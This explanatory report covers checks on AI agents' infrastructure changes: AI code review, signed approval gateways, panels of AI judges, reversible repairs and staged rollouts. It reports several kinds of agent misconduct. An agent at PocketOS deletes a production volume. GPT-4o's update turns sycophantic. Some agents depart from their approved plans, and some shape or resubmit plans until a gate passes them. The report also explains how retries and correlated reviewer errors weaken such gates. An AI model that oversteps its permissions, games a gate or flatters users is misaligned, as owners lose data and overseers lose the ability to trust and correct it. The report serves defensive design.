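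With these figures, the team can estimate what its AI reviewer would do. In the benchmark, about 16.7% of patches to the same project that passed the ordinary tests failed the stricter ones. If the same share of the team's 209 daily changes were wrong, about 35 would be bad. The best setting would stop 19 of them and let 16 through, and at the average false-alarm rate it would also reject 15 good changes. Bad changes would fall from 16.7% to about 9% of those accepted, but nearly half of the rejections would be mistakes that someone would have to sort out.

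Yang, He and colleagues also found that people and the best AI reviewer together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in their test. The researchers built the test so that people had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the AI reviewer found 64.2% of the other half (50 + 0.5 × 64.2). Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from one company's private code, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge from outside the change. The paper also cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but not more serious ones, and saved no time.

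Another way to judge these tools is to check whether developers act on their comments. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer et al., 2026) collected over 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 AI tools and counted a comment as useful if the developer acted on it. This measures whether comments persuade developers, who may ignore correct warnings when hurried. It also leaves out bugs the tools never mentioned.

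### Smaller changes

Keeping each change small should make both kinds of reviewer more effective. Among the 1,000 open-source changes, each one-standard-deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds that an AI reviewer found the bug by 0.591. A reviewer that catches 72% of bugs in a typical change would catch about 60% in a change one standard deviation larger. Changes that mixed code, tests and settings were also harder to review.

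AI tools have so far led to longer changes, as at Meta and the company with the doubling target. Splitting a change in two adds an approval without reducing the number of lines to read. It can also hide a bug that appears only when the two halves work together. AI reviewers' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times higher when it was visible in the change itself than when finding it required looking elsewhere. It is therefore best to split a change between parts that work separately, such as the web shop agent's smaller servers and its shorter database timeout.

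### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may also repeat the author's mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a bug report and fixes the wrong thing. A reviewer built on the same model learned from the same data, so it may misread the report in the same way and find nothing wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

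```
both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)
```

If each reviewer misses 45% of faults (*m* = 45%), two independent reviewers would both miss 20%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 33%, and with perfect correlation they would both miss 45%, no better than one reviewer.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test. One model wrote a program for each of 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

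| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three. That fits the idea of shared blind spots, but Codex improved its own programs by 12.9 percentage points, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second reading. Claude improved Codex's programs more than Codex did, perhaps only because Claude is the better programmer. A different reviewer can also make programs worse, since Codex broke 13 of Claude's correct programs and fixed only three. A reviewer that could only accept or reject wouldn't have broken those programs, though it might have rejected some good ones.

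In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. One review by Claude and one by a different company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may again come from the reviewer's skill. Song couldn't verify some of the records of Claude's reviews. The paper also cites research on more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a reviewer from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

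In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. But when *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in 89 programs that they had written and that provably contained such flaws, the models found 78.7% of them. This suggests that a reviewer does better when it knows what type of fault to look for, although the test included no safe programs, so it can't show how many false alarms the models would raise.

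Public records can't show how much the blind spots overlap, because they usually name the product that wrote or reviewed a change but not the underlying model (*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Until someone measures the overlap with models of equal skill, it is safer to give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the author, such as the date of the last write to each storage volume that the web shop's agent proposes to delete.

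## Approval and execution systems built for AI agents

An approval, whether from a person or a model, protects a live system only if the executor does what the approver agreed to. The agent at PocketOS had a token that could delete a production volume, so it never needed an approval. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that remove or limit this power. In most of them, the agent has no credentials for the live system. It submits a request, and a separate program carries it out only if it comes with a valid approval.

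### KedgeFlow: one approval for one exact action

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) begins with three things that can go wrong after an approval. An agent with permission to shut down a test machine could name a production machine in the request. Two copies of an agent could use the same permission at the same time. Or a request could time out, and the agent, not knowing whether it had worked, could resend it and make the change twice.

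Their example is draining a machine, which means taking it out of active service. Suppose the web shop's agent is moving the shop to smaller machines and wants to drain an old server called web-3.

1. The agent submits a request with two values, the server's name and its version number, which changes whenever someone alters the server's settings. Say the version is 41.
2. An admission program checks the request against the shop's rules and the evidence they require, such as monitoring data or a person's review. If the request passes, the program issues a grant, a signed message that permits this agent to drain web-3 at version 41 before a set time.
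3. The agent presents the grant to a gateway, the only program that can log in to the servers. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the caller's identity, and whether the name and version match the grant. If the agent has changed the name to web-4, the gateway refuses and the grant stays unused.
4. The gateway marks the grant as used in a database that all the gateways share. The database checks and marks the grant in a single operation, so only one of two simultaneous requests can succeed.
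5. The gateway obtains a credential that works only for the target. It confirms that the grant is still valid and that the rules haven't changed, then sends the command.
6. The target drains web-3 only if its version is still 41.

Step 6 is stronger than Terraform's check for stale plans because it checks the resource itself instead of a record of it. But it needs a target that can check the version and make the change in a single operation, which He and Yu call Level A. At Level B, the gateway checks just before it sends the command, so someone could still alter the server in between. The slow Enactor in AWS's October 2025 outage had a similar gap. At Level C, the gateway can only observe the result afterwards.

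The condition also has to cover the fact that matters to the decision. Writing to a storage volume may not change its version number, so an approval to delete one of the shop's volumes should still depend on the date of the last write.

### What happens on a timeout

If the gateway sends the drain command and gets no answer, the server may or may not have stopped taking requests. The gateway records the outcome as "Unknown" and leaves the grant marked as used, so the gateway refuses if the agent tries again, even with a new request number.

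A separate query can later change "Unknown" to "Committed", but only if it finds evidence linked to that attempt. Web-3 being out of service isn't enough, since someone else could have drained it. The query never resends the command. If the drain didn't happen, the agent needs a new approval, and the approver needs proof that the earlier command had no effect and can no longer arrive.

This is stricter than necessary for draining a server, because draining it twice has the same effect as draining it once. It is useful for actions such as ordering a new server or paying an invoice, where a repeat costs money.

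He and Yu tested this design with a simulated target on one computer. They used scripted requests instead of an AI model and did not compare the design with another system. In one test, 6,560 simultaneous attempts competed for 82 grants, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each grant. In another, 32 requests with the same grant reached the gateway together, and the target changed once. In the timeout test, the target made the change but returned an error, and the gateway blocked the retry. All 58 tests passed, which is good evidence for the logic of steps 3 to 6 but not for how the system would behave after a crash. If the gateway crashes just after step 4, the grant is used up with no recorded result, and the software can't yet repair this.

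One test deliberately used a rule that was too permissive, and the system approved a harmful drain and carried it out exactly as approved. The same would have happened at Atlassian, where a grant would have listed the 883 wrong identifiers and the gateway would have deleted those sites. Binding an approval to exact values guards against later changes but doesn't catch mistakes in the approved values.

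Separate approvals can also conflict. In He and Yu's example, a service has three machines and needs two. If two agents each get permission to drain a different machine, KedgeFlow carries out both requests and the service falls below its minimum. KedgeFlow also can't stop a request that doesn't go through the gateway. The simulated target refused three attempts to reach it directly, but a real company would have to find and restrict every token like the one at PocketOS.

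### A panel of AI judges

KedgeFlow's tests use a simple stand-in for the admission step, so they don't show how to decide which requests deserve a grant. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give that decision to a panel of AI models. Here the agent submits the action, the conditions that must still hold afterwards (for example, that a usable backup exists) and a record of what it looked at. A formula then scores the risk:

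```
base risk = max(blast radius × privilege, g × irreversibility, d × data sensitivity)
risk      = 1 − (1 − base risk) × (1 − u × uncertainty)
```

All the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the constants *g*, *d* and *u*. Suppose the shop's agent wants to delete one storage volume, and the operator rates the blast radius at 0.1, privilege at 0.5, irreversibility at 1, data sensitivity at 0.3 and uncertainty at 0.2. With *g* and *d* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.5, the base risk is 0.9 and the risk is 0.91. The average of the five ratings is 0.42, so taking the maximum keeps several low ratings from offsetting a high one.

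The score determines the size of the panel, which had two, four or seven judges in the tests. The judges come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer. Each works in isolation, with no network access, and reads a copy of the system's state that the control software collected. The judges therefore don't depend entirely on information from the proposing agent.

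Each judge signs a vote that is valid only for this action, this evidence and the current state of that part of the system. Votes from judges with better records count for more, and the total needed for approval rises with the risk. Judges in critical roles can veto. An execution gate, which is ordinary code, then recalculates which judges should have voted and checks their signatures and the total before making the change.

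He and Yu tested the panel on 500 invented requests, of which 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 of these to set the weights and thresholds. The results below cover the 370 unambiguous requests among the other 400, with five runs of each.

| Who decides | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
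| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The last row means about 2 wrong approvals in 600 runs. That rate is low, but He and Yu wrote both the test cases and the judges' roles. For example, one type of unsafe request deletes the only usable backup, and one judge's role is to protect backups. When the judges had generic roles instead, the panel approved 14.8% of the unsafe actions. An operator's next accident may not match any of the roles, so the error rate in real use could be much higher than 0.3%.

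The panel also depends on its judges making different mistakes. In a simulation, it approved 0.1% of the unsafe actions when the judges' errors were independent and 8.4% when they were perfectly correlated.

About a third of the clear cases were unsafe, far more than an operator would normally see. With the mix in the earlier examples, 200 harmful changes in 10,000, the panel's error rates imply that it would let through about one harmful change and reject about 300 harmless ones. Roughly three in five rejections would be mistakes that people had to sort out. That may be acceptable for deletions and firewall changes but would be tiresome for routine restarts. Median check times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. He and Yu compare this with 12 minutes for a human approver, a figure they assumed.

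### A certificate and a broker

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, place the panel inside a larger process that also decides how much checking each action needs.

| Example action | Check required |
| --- | --- |
| Restarting a program that stores no data | Fixed rules |
| Adding machines automatically, or a rollback | Panel of judges |
| Changing a firewall, or exporting logs | Panel of judges and human approval |
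| Deleting audit logs | Never allowed without a person |

One system's request categories resemble ITIL's standard, normal and emergency changes, except that a program classifies each request. If a request passes its checks, the system issues a signed certificate that contains the request, a fingerprint of the evidence, the votes, the version of the rules and an expiry time. Only one program, the broker, can change the infrastructure, and it checks the certificate immediately before acting. It also checks that nobody has revoked the approval and that the live system still matches the evidence closely enough.

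In one example, an agent tries to fix an outage by opening a port in the firewall. The request goes to the panel and then to people for approval. If someone changes the same firewall settings after the approval, the broker aborts. The broker also refuses high-risk actions when it can't check whether an approval has been revoked, so it fails closed, unlike the push software in Google's 2016 outage.

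The evaluation used another 500 requests, which three engineers had labelled with the right decision and the right level of checking. The system chose the same level as the engineers 96.8% of the time and needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than sending every request to a person. It admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%, but He and Yu don't say how many of the requests were unsafe, so this rate is hard to interpret. If it means 0.4% of all requests and only a tenth were unsafe, the system admitted 4% of the unsafe ones.

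He and Yu list seven alternatives, including human approval of everything, and describe the weaknesses of each, but give no measurements. The targets were simulated, and everything ran on one workstation. Three judges took a median of 185 milliseconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for two judges in the panel study. He and Yu don't name the models, but these judges were probably much simpler. If so, the panel's 0.3% error rate doesn't carry over to this system.

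### STRATUS: an agent that must be able to undo each step

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an AI agent repair a failing cloud service without anyone's approval and relies instead on undoing failed repairs. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo the repair if it fails. The detection and diagnosis agents can read the live system but not change it, and only one agent can make changes at a time.

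Before each repair, the system records the current state and calculates its severity, a weighted total of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. The repair agent can then run up to 20 commands. If the severity has not increased afterwards, the repair stays. If it has, the undo agent, which despite its name follows a fixed procedure, reverses the commands from last to first, and the repair agent can then try something else.

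In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, draining a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity climbs from 15 to 30, so the system undoes the repair and returns to 15. They prove that the severity never exceeds its starting level, but only for the states that other agents see between repairs. Customers would still experience the severity of 30. The limit of 20 commands keeps that period short but doesn't limit how high the severity rises.

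STRATUS blocks any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The shop's plan to delete storage volumes needed this gate most. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that effects on outside systems can be hard to reverse.

The proof also assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, which isn't true of a metastable failure like the one the shop's shorter database timeout could start. STRATUS would keep a change that does its harm later, such as the 90-day expiry on the shop's backups, because no alert would go off. Its rule of one writer at a time applies only to its own agents, so an undo might erase an engineer's manual changes made in the meantime.

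Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two public collections of cloud failures for agents to repair. With each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents. They credit much of this to undoing and retrying, which lets the agent try a risky repair and reverse it if it fails. So the reversal gate made the agent more useful as well as safer. These benchmark results don't show how often STRATUS would damage a real service.

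### What ordinary code enforces

Each of these systems uses ordinary code for some decisions and a model for others. The code applies the same rule every time, whatever the agent writes in its request.

| System | Enforced by ordinary code | Left to a model's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KedgeFlow | Exact values, single use, expiry, no retry after a timeout | Nothing in the gateway, though the rules may accept a model's opinion as evidence |
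| Semantic Quorum Assurance | Choice of judges, signatures, vote totals, vetoes | Whether the action is safe |
| Sovereign Assurance Boundary | Fixed rules, certificate checks, revocation | The judges' votes |
| STRATUS | Read-only access, 20-command limit, undo | The diagnosis and the choice of repair |

Some of the rules in the middle column depend on estimates, so a program can calculate a risk score correctly and still get a misleading result if somebody has underestimated the blast radius. In the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, such an error could send a dangerous action to the fixed rules alone, without review by the judges or a person. The system assigned a different level of checking than the engineers did in 3.2% of cases. He and Yu say they designed it to err towards more checking, but they don't report how many of those cases got less than the engineers chose.

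Evidence from live services is still scarce. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found many controlled evaluations but far fewer studies of agents in sustained use. Some operators run agents to diagnose and handle incidents. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), one such deployment, DualLane, still had 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year. The same review notes that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that no results have been independently replicated.

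None of the four evaluations measured the safety of the simplest existing arrangement, in which the agent writes a Terraform plan, a person approves the saved file and a separate program applies it. Without that comparison, operators can't tell how much safety the signed grants, panels and certificates add to tools they may already have.

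## Which parts of the precedent hold for AI-generated plans

The systems in the previous section make an agent do what somebody approved. Whether the four gates would also catch a bad plan depends on six assumptions, which engineers rarely state because they usually hold for software releases: many similar servers exist, so one can go first; harm soon shows in a metric; the operator can undo the change; the plan describes its effects; the author hasn't shaped the change to satisfy the gate; and a fault in one change is unrelated to faults in the next. An AI agent's plan can break any of these assumptions, though operators can often compensate.

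### One unit can go first

AWS can try a release on one machine because it has thousands that do the same job. An agent's plan often concerns things that exist only once, such as the web shop's orders table or its account with the hosting company. Even when a plan covers several things of the same kind, they may differ in ways that matter. If the agent deletes one of 40 unused storage volumes and nothing goes wrong, the owner still doesn't know whether the other 39 are safe to delete, because each holds different data.

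But the companies that make agents do have comparison groups. If 10,000 shops use the same agent, its maker can give a new version to 100 of them and compare how often the two versions' plans fail or need reversing. This is a true canary, but it tests the agent and not the plan. A version that writes good plans for those 100 shops can still write a terrible one for a shop with an unusual setup, such as one whose only backup is on an unlabelled disk.

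An operator can test a particular plan by rehearsing it on a copy. Nobody can copy a factory this way, but some databases now offer branches, writable copies that share all unchanged data with the original and so take up little extra storage. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts a shop's customers into loyalty tiers. The agent creates a branch and adds a column for the tier, then makes a second branch from the first and fills in the column. Tests show that almost every customer has landed in the lowest tier, so the agent makes another branch from the first and tries new thresholds. Only the version that passes reaches the main database.

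Ang and colleagues found that no current system could support this kind of work at scale. Of the two most complete products, Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them, while Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) also reports that none of the five databases it tested finished its benchmark. These results matter less for approving plans, because the tests simulate agents that explore hundreds or thousands of possible states, and the shop needs only one or two branches to rehearse one plan.

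A rehearsal on real data would also have helped Atlassian, whose staging environment didn't contain its customers' identifiers. Running the script on a branch of the live database would have revealed that it deleted whole sites, without affecting customers. But a branch gets no customer traffic, so a rehearsal there can't show how the database performs on a busy day, such as a Saturday in December. A branch also goes out of date as new orders arrive, much as a Terraform plan does when the infrastructure changes.

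### Harm shows soon in a metric

Two AI companies have published accounts of faults in how their models behaved that got through their own staged releases.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had gone through three kinds of check on its behaviour. It did well on the company's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Specialist staff tried it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. Then a small number of users got it in an A/B test, which is a canary with people in place of servers, and they seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test and A/B results,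 despite the testers' doubts.

OpenAI began the full release of its GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

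The update therefore passed the canary test. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but running the same measurements for longer might only have confirmed the good result. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who enjoys being agreed with clicks thumbs-up right away, and any harm comes later, when they act on the advice.

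The second case involved the software that runs a model, not the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how traffic was shared out made this far more common, and the figure reached 16% in the worst hour.
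- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- At about the same time, new code triggered a latent defect in a compiler, the program that prepares code for a particular chip. The model could then lose the most probable next word from its options.

Anthropic gives new versions to small canary groups first and runs benchmarks, but its evaluations didn't detect a decline in Claude's response quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them to a traffic change made that day. The fix for a routing bug reached the last platform on 18 September, about six weeks after the bug appeared.

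Misrouting that affects few requests can be hard for a canary to detect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users rate 5% of normal answers as bad and 10% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of bad ratings rises from 5% to 5.04%. An operator would need about 3.7 million rated answers in each group to detect that rise, by the formula used earlier for the shop's canary. If 16% are misrouted, the share rises to 5.8%, and about 10,000 per group are enough. The overall share also doesn't show how the bad answers were spread among users. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code in the period had at least one misrouted message, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

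Both cases are about models, not plans that a model wrote, and a bad infrastructure plan often has more obvious symptoms. If the shop's smaller servers can't handle the load, requests fail and the canary detects it. So the assumption holds for many plans an agent would write in software operations. It fails for data loss that nobody has checked for yet, for slightly worse advice, and for faults that appear only under unusual conditions, like the defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage.

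In both cases, people noticed what the measurements missed, so one remedy is to treat complaints as a measurement. Google's Detectr tool uses a language model to group posts, support requests and forum messages into possible outages. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) reports that Detectr has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total, but gives no false-alarm rate. OpenAI promised to let qualitative doubts block a release even when the A/B tests look good. For plans, the operator could require the agent to name, for each step, the measurement that would reveal harm and how long that would take. If a step has no such measurement, the operator shouldn't treat a canary that shows no problems as evidence that the step is safe.

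### The step can be undone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions agents take, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but Claude classified the calls and couldn't always tell real actions from tests, and the sample overrepresents long coding sessions with many calls.

The share of plans with an irreversible step is also higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If such calls were spread at random, a plan of 50 calls would have a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^50). But they probably cluster, so most coding plans would contain none and a customer-service plan might contain several. Waghmare and Sufi's drafts give the highest severity rating to more than half of the tools that can change something, so agents may have many dangerous tools available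 and seldom use them. That is reassuring, but an agent can still use one, as happened at PocketOS.

Irreversible calls are rare enough to make a strict gate practical. If a firm's agents make 10,000 calls a day, about 80 would be irreversible, and a person checking each for two minutes would need 2 hours and 40 minutes. The firm then needs a reliable way to pick out the 80. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) explains that Google labels each tool an agent can use by its potential impact, for example as safe, reversible or destructive. A second check considers the circumstances. For example, restoring an old version of a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration.

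Releasing many changes also makes each one harder to undo, because restoring an old version removes everything released since, possibly including security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. They recommend feature flags and corrections that AI writes and releases quickly. Feature flags are well tested, but the quick corrections need more evidence than their paper offers, given how often hurried fixes have failed at Google.

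### The plan describes its own effects

When Terraform applies a saved plan, it carries out only the actions in that plan. An agent's plan is often just text, and the same agent then decides how to carry it out. In coding sessions that Anthropic analyzed, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. An owner who approves "delete the unused volumes" approves the aim but leaves the agent to choose which volumes to delete.

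Agents also depart from their own plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, had three models write a plan and then work through it one action at a time. A program checked whether each run completed the planned steps in order. According to the abstract, 22–45% of runs did so on three of the four benchmarks, although the paper's table also includes a result of 12%. Agents completed longer plans in order less often. For one model on web-browsing tasks, the share fell from 62% for the shortest plans to 4% for plans of more than ten steps.

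The test ignores extra actions between the planned steps, so it may understate the problem for approvals. An agent that did everything on its list and also deleted a database would pass. But the models tested were fairly small, and stronger ones may follow a plan better.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs. The instructions told the agents to find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and check the patch. Compliance varied by model, and repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. Their score for compliance is the geometric mean of three ratios:

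```
compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × no extra phases)^(1/3)
```

An agent gets a score of (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63, if it finds the bug and patches it but skips both kinds of test. The two skipped phases would have shown whether the patch worked, so a passable score can hide a dangerous omission. The study also found that a poor plan did more harm than no plan, and that even sensible extra phases could lower the success rate when they didn't match the model's usual way of working. Reviewers who try to improve a plan before approving it could therefore make the agent less likely to succeed.

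The executor can also change after the approval. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change that was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

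Operators can solve much of this by not relying on the agent's description. Google requires every system that agents use to offer a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action before anything changes. A separate control program turns the agent's request into a concrete plan, checks it and carries it out. KedgeFlow's gateway blocks any action whose values differ from the approved ones. Enforcing a plan need not make agents less useful. When Oota and colleagues replaced the free-running agent with programs that enforced the plan's structure, success on a set of bug-fixing tasks rose from 36% to 44%. On simulated household tasks it rose from 48% to 92%, but the most successful method carried out several plans and kept the best result, which nobody can do on a live system.

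### The author doesn't shape the change to satisfy the gate

Engineers sometimes shape a change to get it past the gate, for example by splitting a risky change into parts that each look harmless. But they usually want the service to work, and they may be the ones on call when it doesn't. An agent's behaviour depends on what its training rewarded, which may be closer to passing the gate than to running a good service.

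This can happen without any intention to deceive. The GPT-4o update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating, so a good result was likely whether or not the model had become better for its users. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Retries can weaken a gate. Suppose a gate catches 90% of bad plans, and an agent revises and resubmits its plan after each rejection. If every version is still bad and has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Researchers have also reported that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make a good rehearsal weaker evidence of what the agent will do afterwards.

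Separation of duties already accounts for the possibility that an author is dishonest. Google applies a version of it to AI agents by isolating the agent that writes the code from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result. An operator can also count rejected attempts, send a plan to a person after the second rejection, and keep some measurements out of both the training and the agent's view. The most dependable protection is a limit that works whatever the agent is trying to do. For example, an agent without permission to delete volumes can't delete them, however persuasive its plan is.

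### Faults in successive changes are independent

Suppose 1,000 shops each shorten a database timeout, and each has a 1% chance of ending up with a harmful value. If 1,000 engineers choose separately, about ten shops have trouble, probably on different days. If one model chooses for all of them by the same reasoning, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no shop has trouble and a 1% chance that they all do, perhaps during the same December sales.

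Using agents from several companies helps less than expected because models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found one pair from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Operators could use the same measure for reviewers. If 40 of 100 known-bad plans got past at least one of two reviewers, and 24 got past both for the same reason, the figure would be 60%.

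Changes can also interact. OpenAI tested the adjustments in its April update separately, and each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. At Anthropic, a workaround from December 2024 hid the compiler defect until August 2025, when engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem and removed the workaround. The routing bug likewise affected few requests until an ordinary traffic change greatly increased the number.

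When agents fail alike, the first failure is a warning about all the others. If one shop's new timeout causes an outage, the agent's maker can find every shop with the same setting and reverse it before December. That requires a record of which version of the agent wrote each plan, and a way to stop all the agents. Google has an emergency control that can pause all agents' actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval.

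### Stricter gates than people accept

Agents can work under rules that many engineers would resent, such as asking permission for each command, waiting a day before every deletion, or having no standing password. Google gives its agents access only when they need it and only to what the task requires. At first, a person approves everything they do. An agent may act alone only on a specific, well-defined type of incident, and only after it has consistently matched human experts' decisions over a sustained period. Even then, the control program sends a request back to a person if the risk looks unusually high. AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, handles minor incidents by itself but still needs approval for critical operations.

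Google's approach resembles the algorithm at Rogers that relaxed its checks after each success, but it is safer because Google grants freedom for one type of action, whereas Rogers extended it to a different type. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't say how often it chose the wrong action.

The people around the agents are more likely to loosen the gates. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and argues against requiring people to approve every action. Anthropic sells the product, but its argument fits the record of change advisory boards.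 But people can only interrupt an agent if they have time, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Strict gates also slow changes down. Google expects AI to quadruple the number of changes its engineers make, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that traditional canaries and bake times will become bottlenecks. They propose faster automated checks, which would help catch crashes and errors but not faults that take time to appear.

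### The web shop's plan at the four gates

The agent's three steps can all go through the same pipeline, but each gate does a different amount of work for each step.

| Gate | 1. Smaller servers | 2. Shorter database timeout | 3. Delete unused volumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | Useful: the owner can weigh the saving against the busiest hour | Weak unless the reviewer knows how the software retries queries | Essential: the last chance to stop a mistake |
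| Preview | Useful: lists the servers to replace and any data on them | Weak: shows one number changing | Essential: lists the exact volumes |
| Staged exposure | Strong: one small server against a new one of the old size | Weak: all ten servers share the database, and December's load is missing | None: no metric changes |
| Reversal | Strong while the old machines exist | Works only before repeated queries build up | None, unless the shop copies the volumes first |

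Moving to smaller servers is the step closest to an ordinary software release. The agent replaces one server, and after about half an hour the shop has enough requests to detect a doubling of errors. The owner should still wait until after a busy Saturday to replace the others, and keep the old machines for another week or so. If the small server is too slow, the shop sends its traffic back to the old one.

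The shop should start the timeout change only after the first step is finished, because the two could interact. The new, smaller servers may take longer to process the database's answers, so a timeout that suits the old ones may be too short. A canary on one server would catch an obviously bad value. The shop can look for the delayed fault by replaying last December's traffic at full speed against a copy of the database, using servers of the new size.

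It also needs a fixed limit on database load, since comparing servers can miss problems that affect all of them. In the earlier example, the database normally handled 100 queries a second and could manage 200. An automatic rollback at 150 would restore the old timeout while the database could still catch up. The owner should be able to switch back to the old value until the December sales are over. If the replay isn't possible, the owner could leave the timeout alone until January, and the shop would lose a few months of a probably small saving.

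Deleting one volume first would tell the owner almost nothing, so the shop has only the preview and the approval to rely on. The preview should come from the hosting company's records, not the agent's summary, and show each volume's name, size, last write time and any existing copy. The owner approves that exact list. Immediately before each deletion, the executor checks that no server uses the volume and that nobody has written to it since the approval, and stops if either check fails. The agent should have no token that can delete a volume.

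Copying the volumes first would add the missing gate by making the deletion reversible. If the owner refuses to pay for the copies, someone who knows the data should open every volume on the list before approving its deletion.
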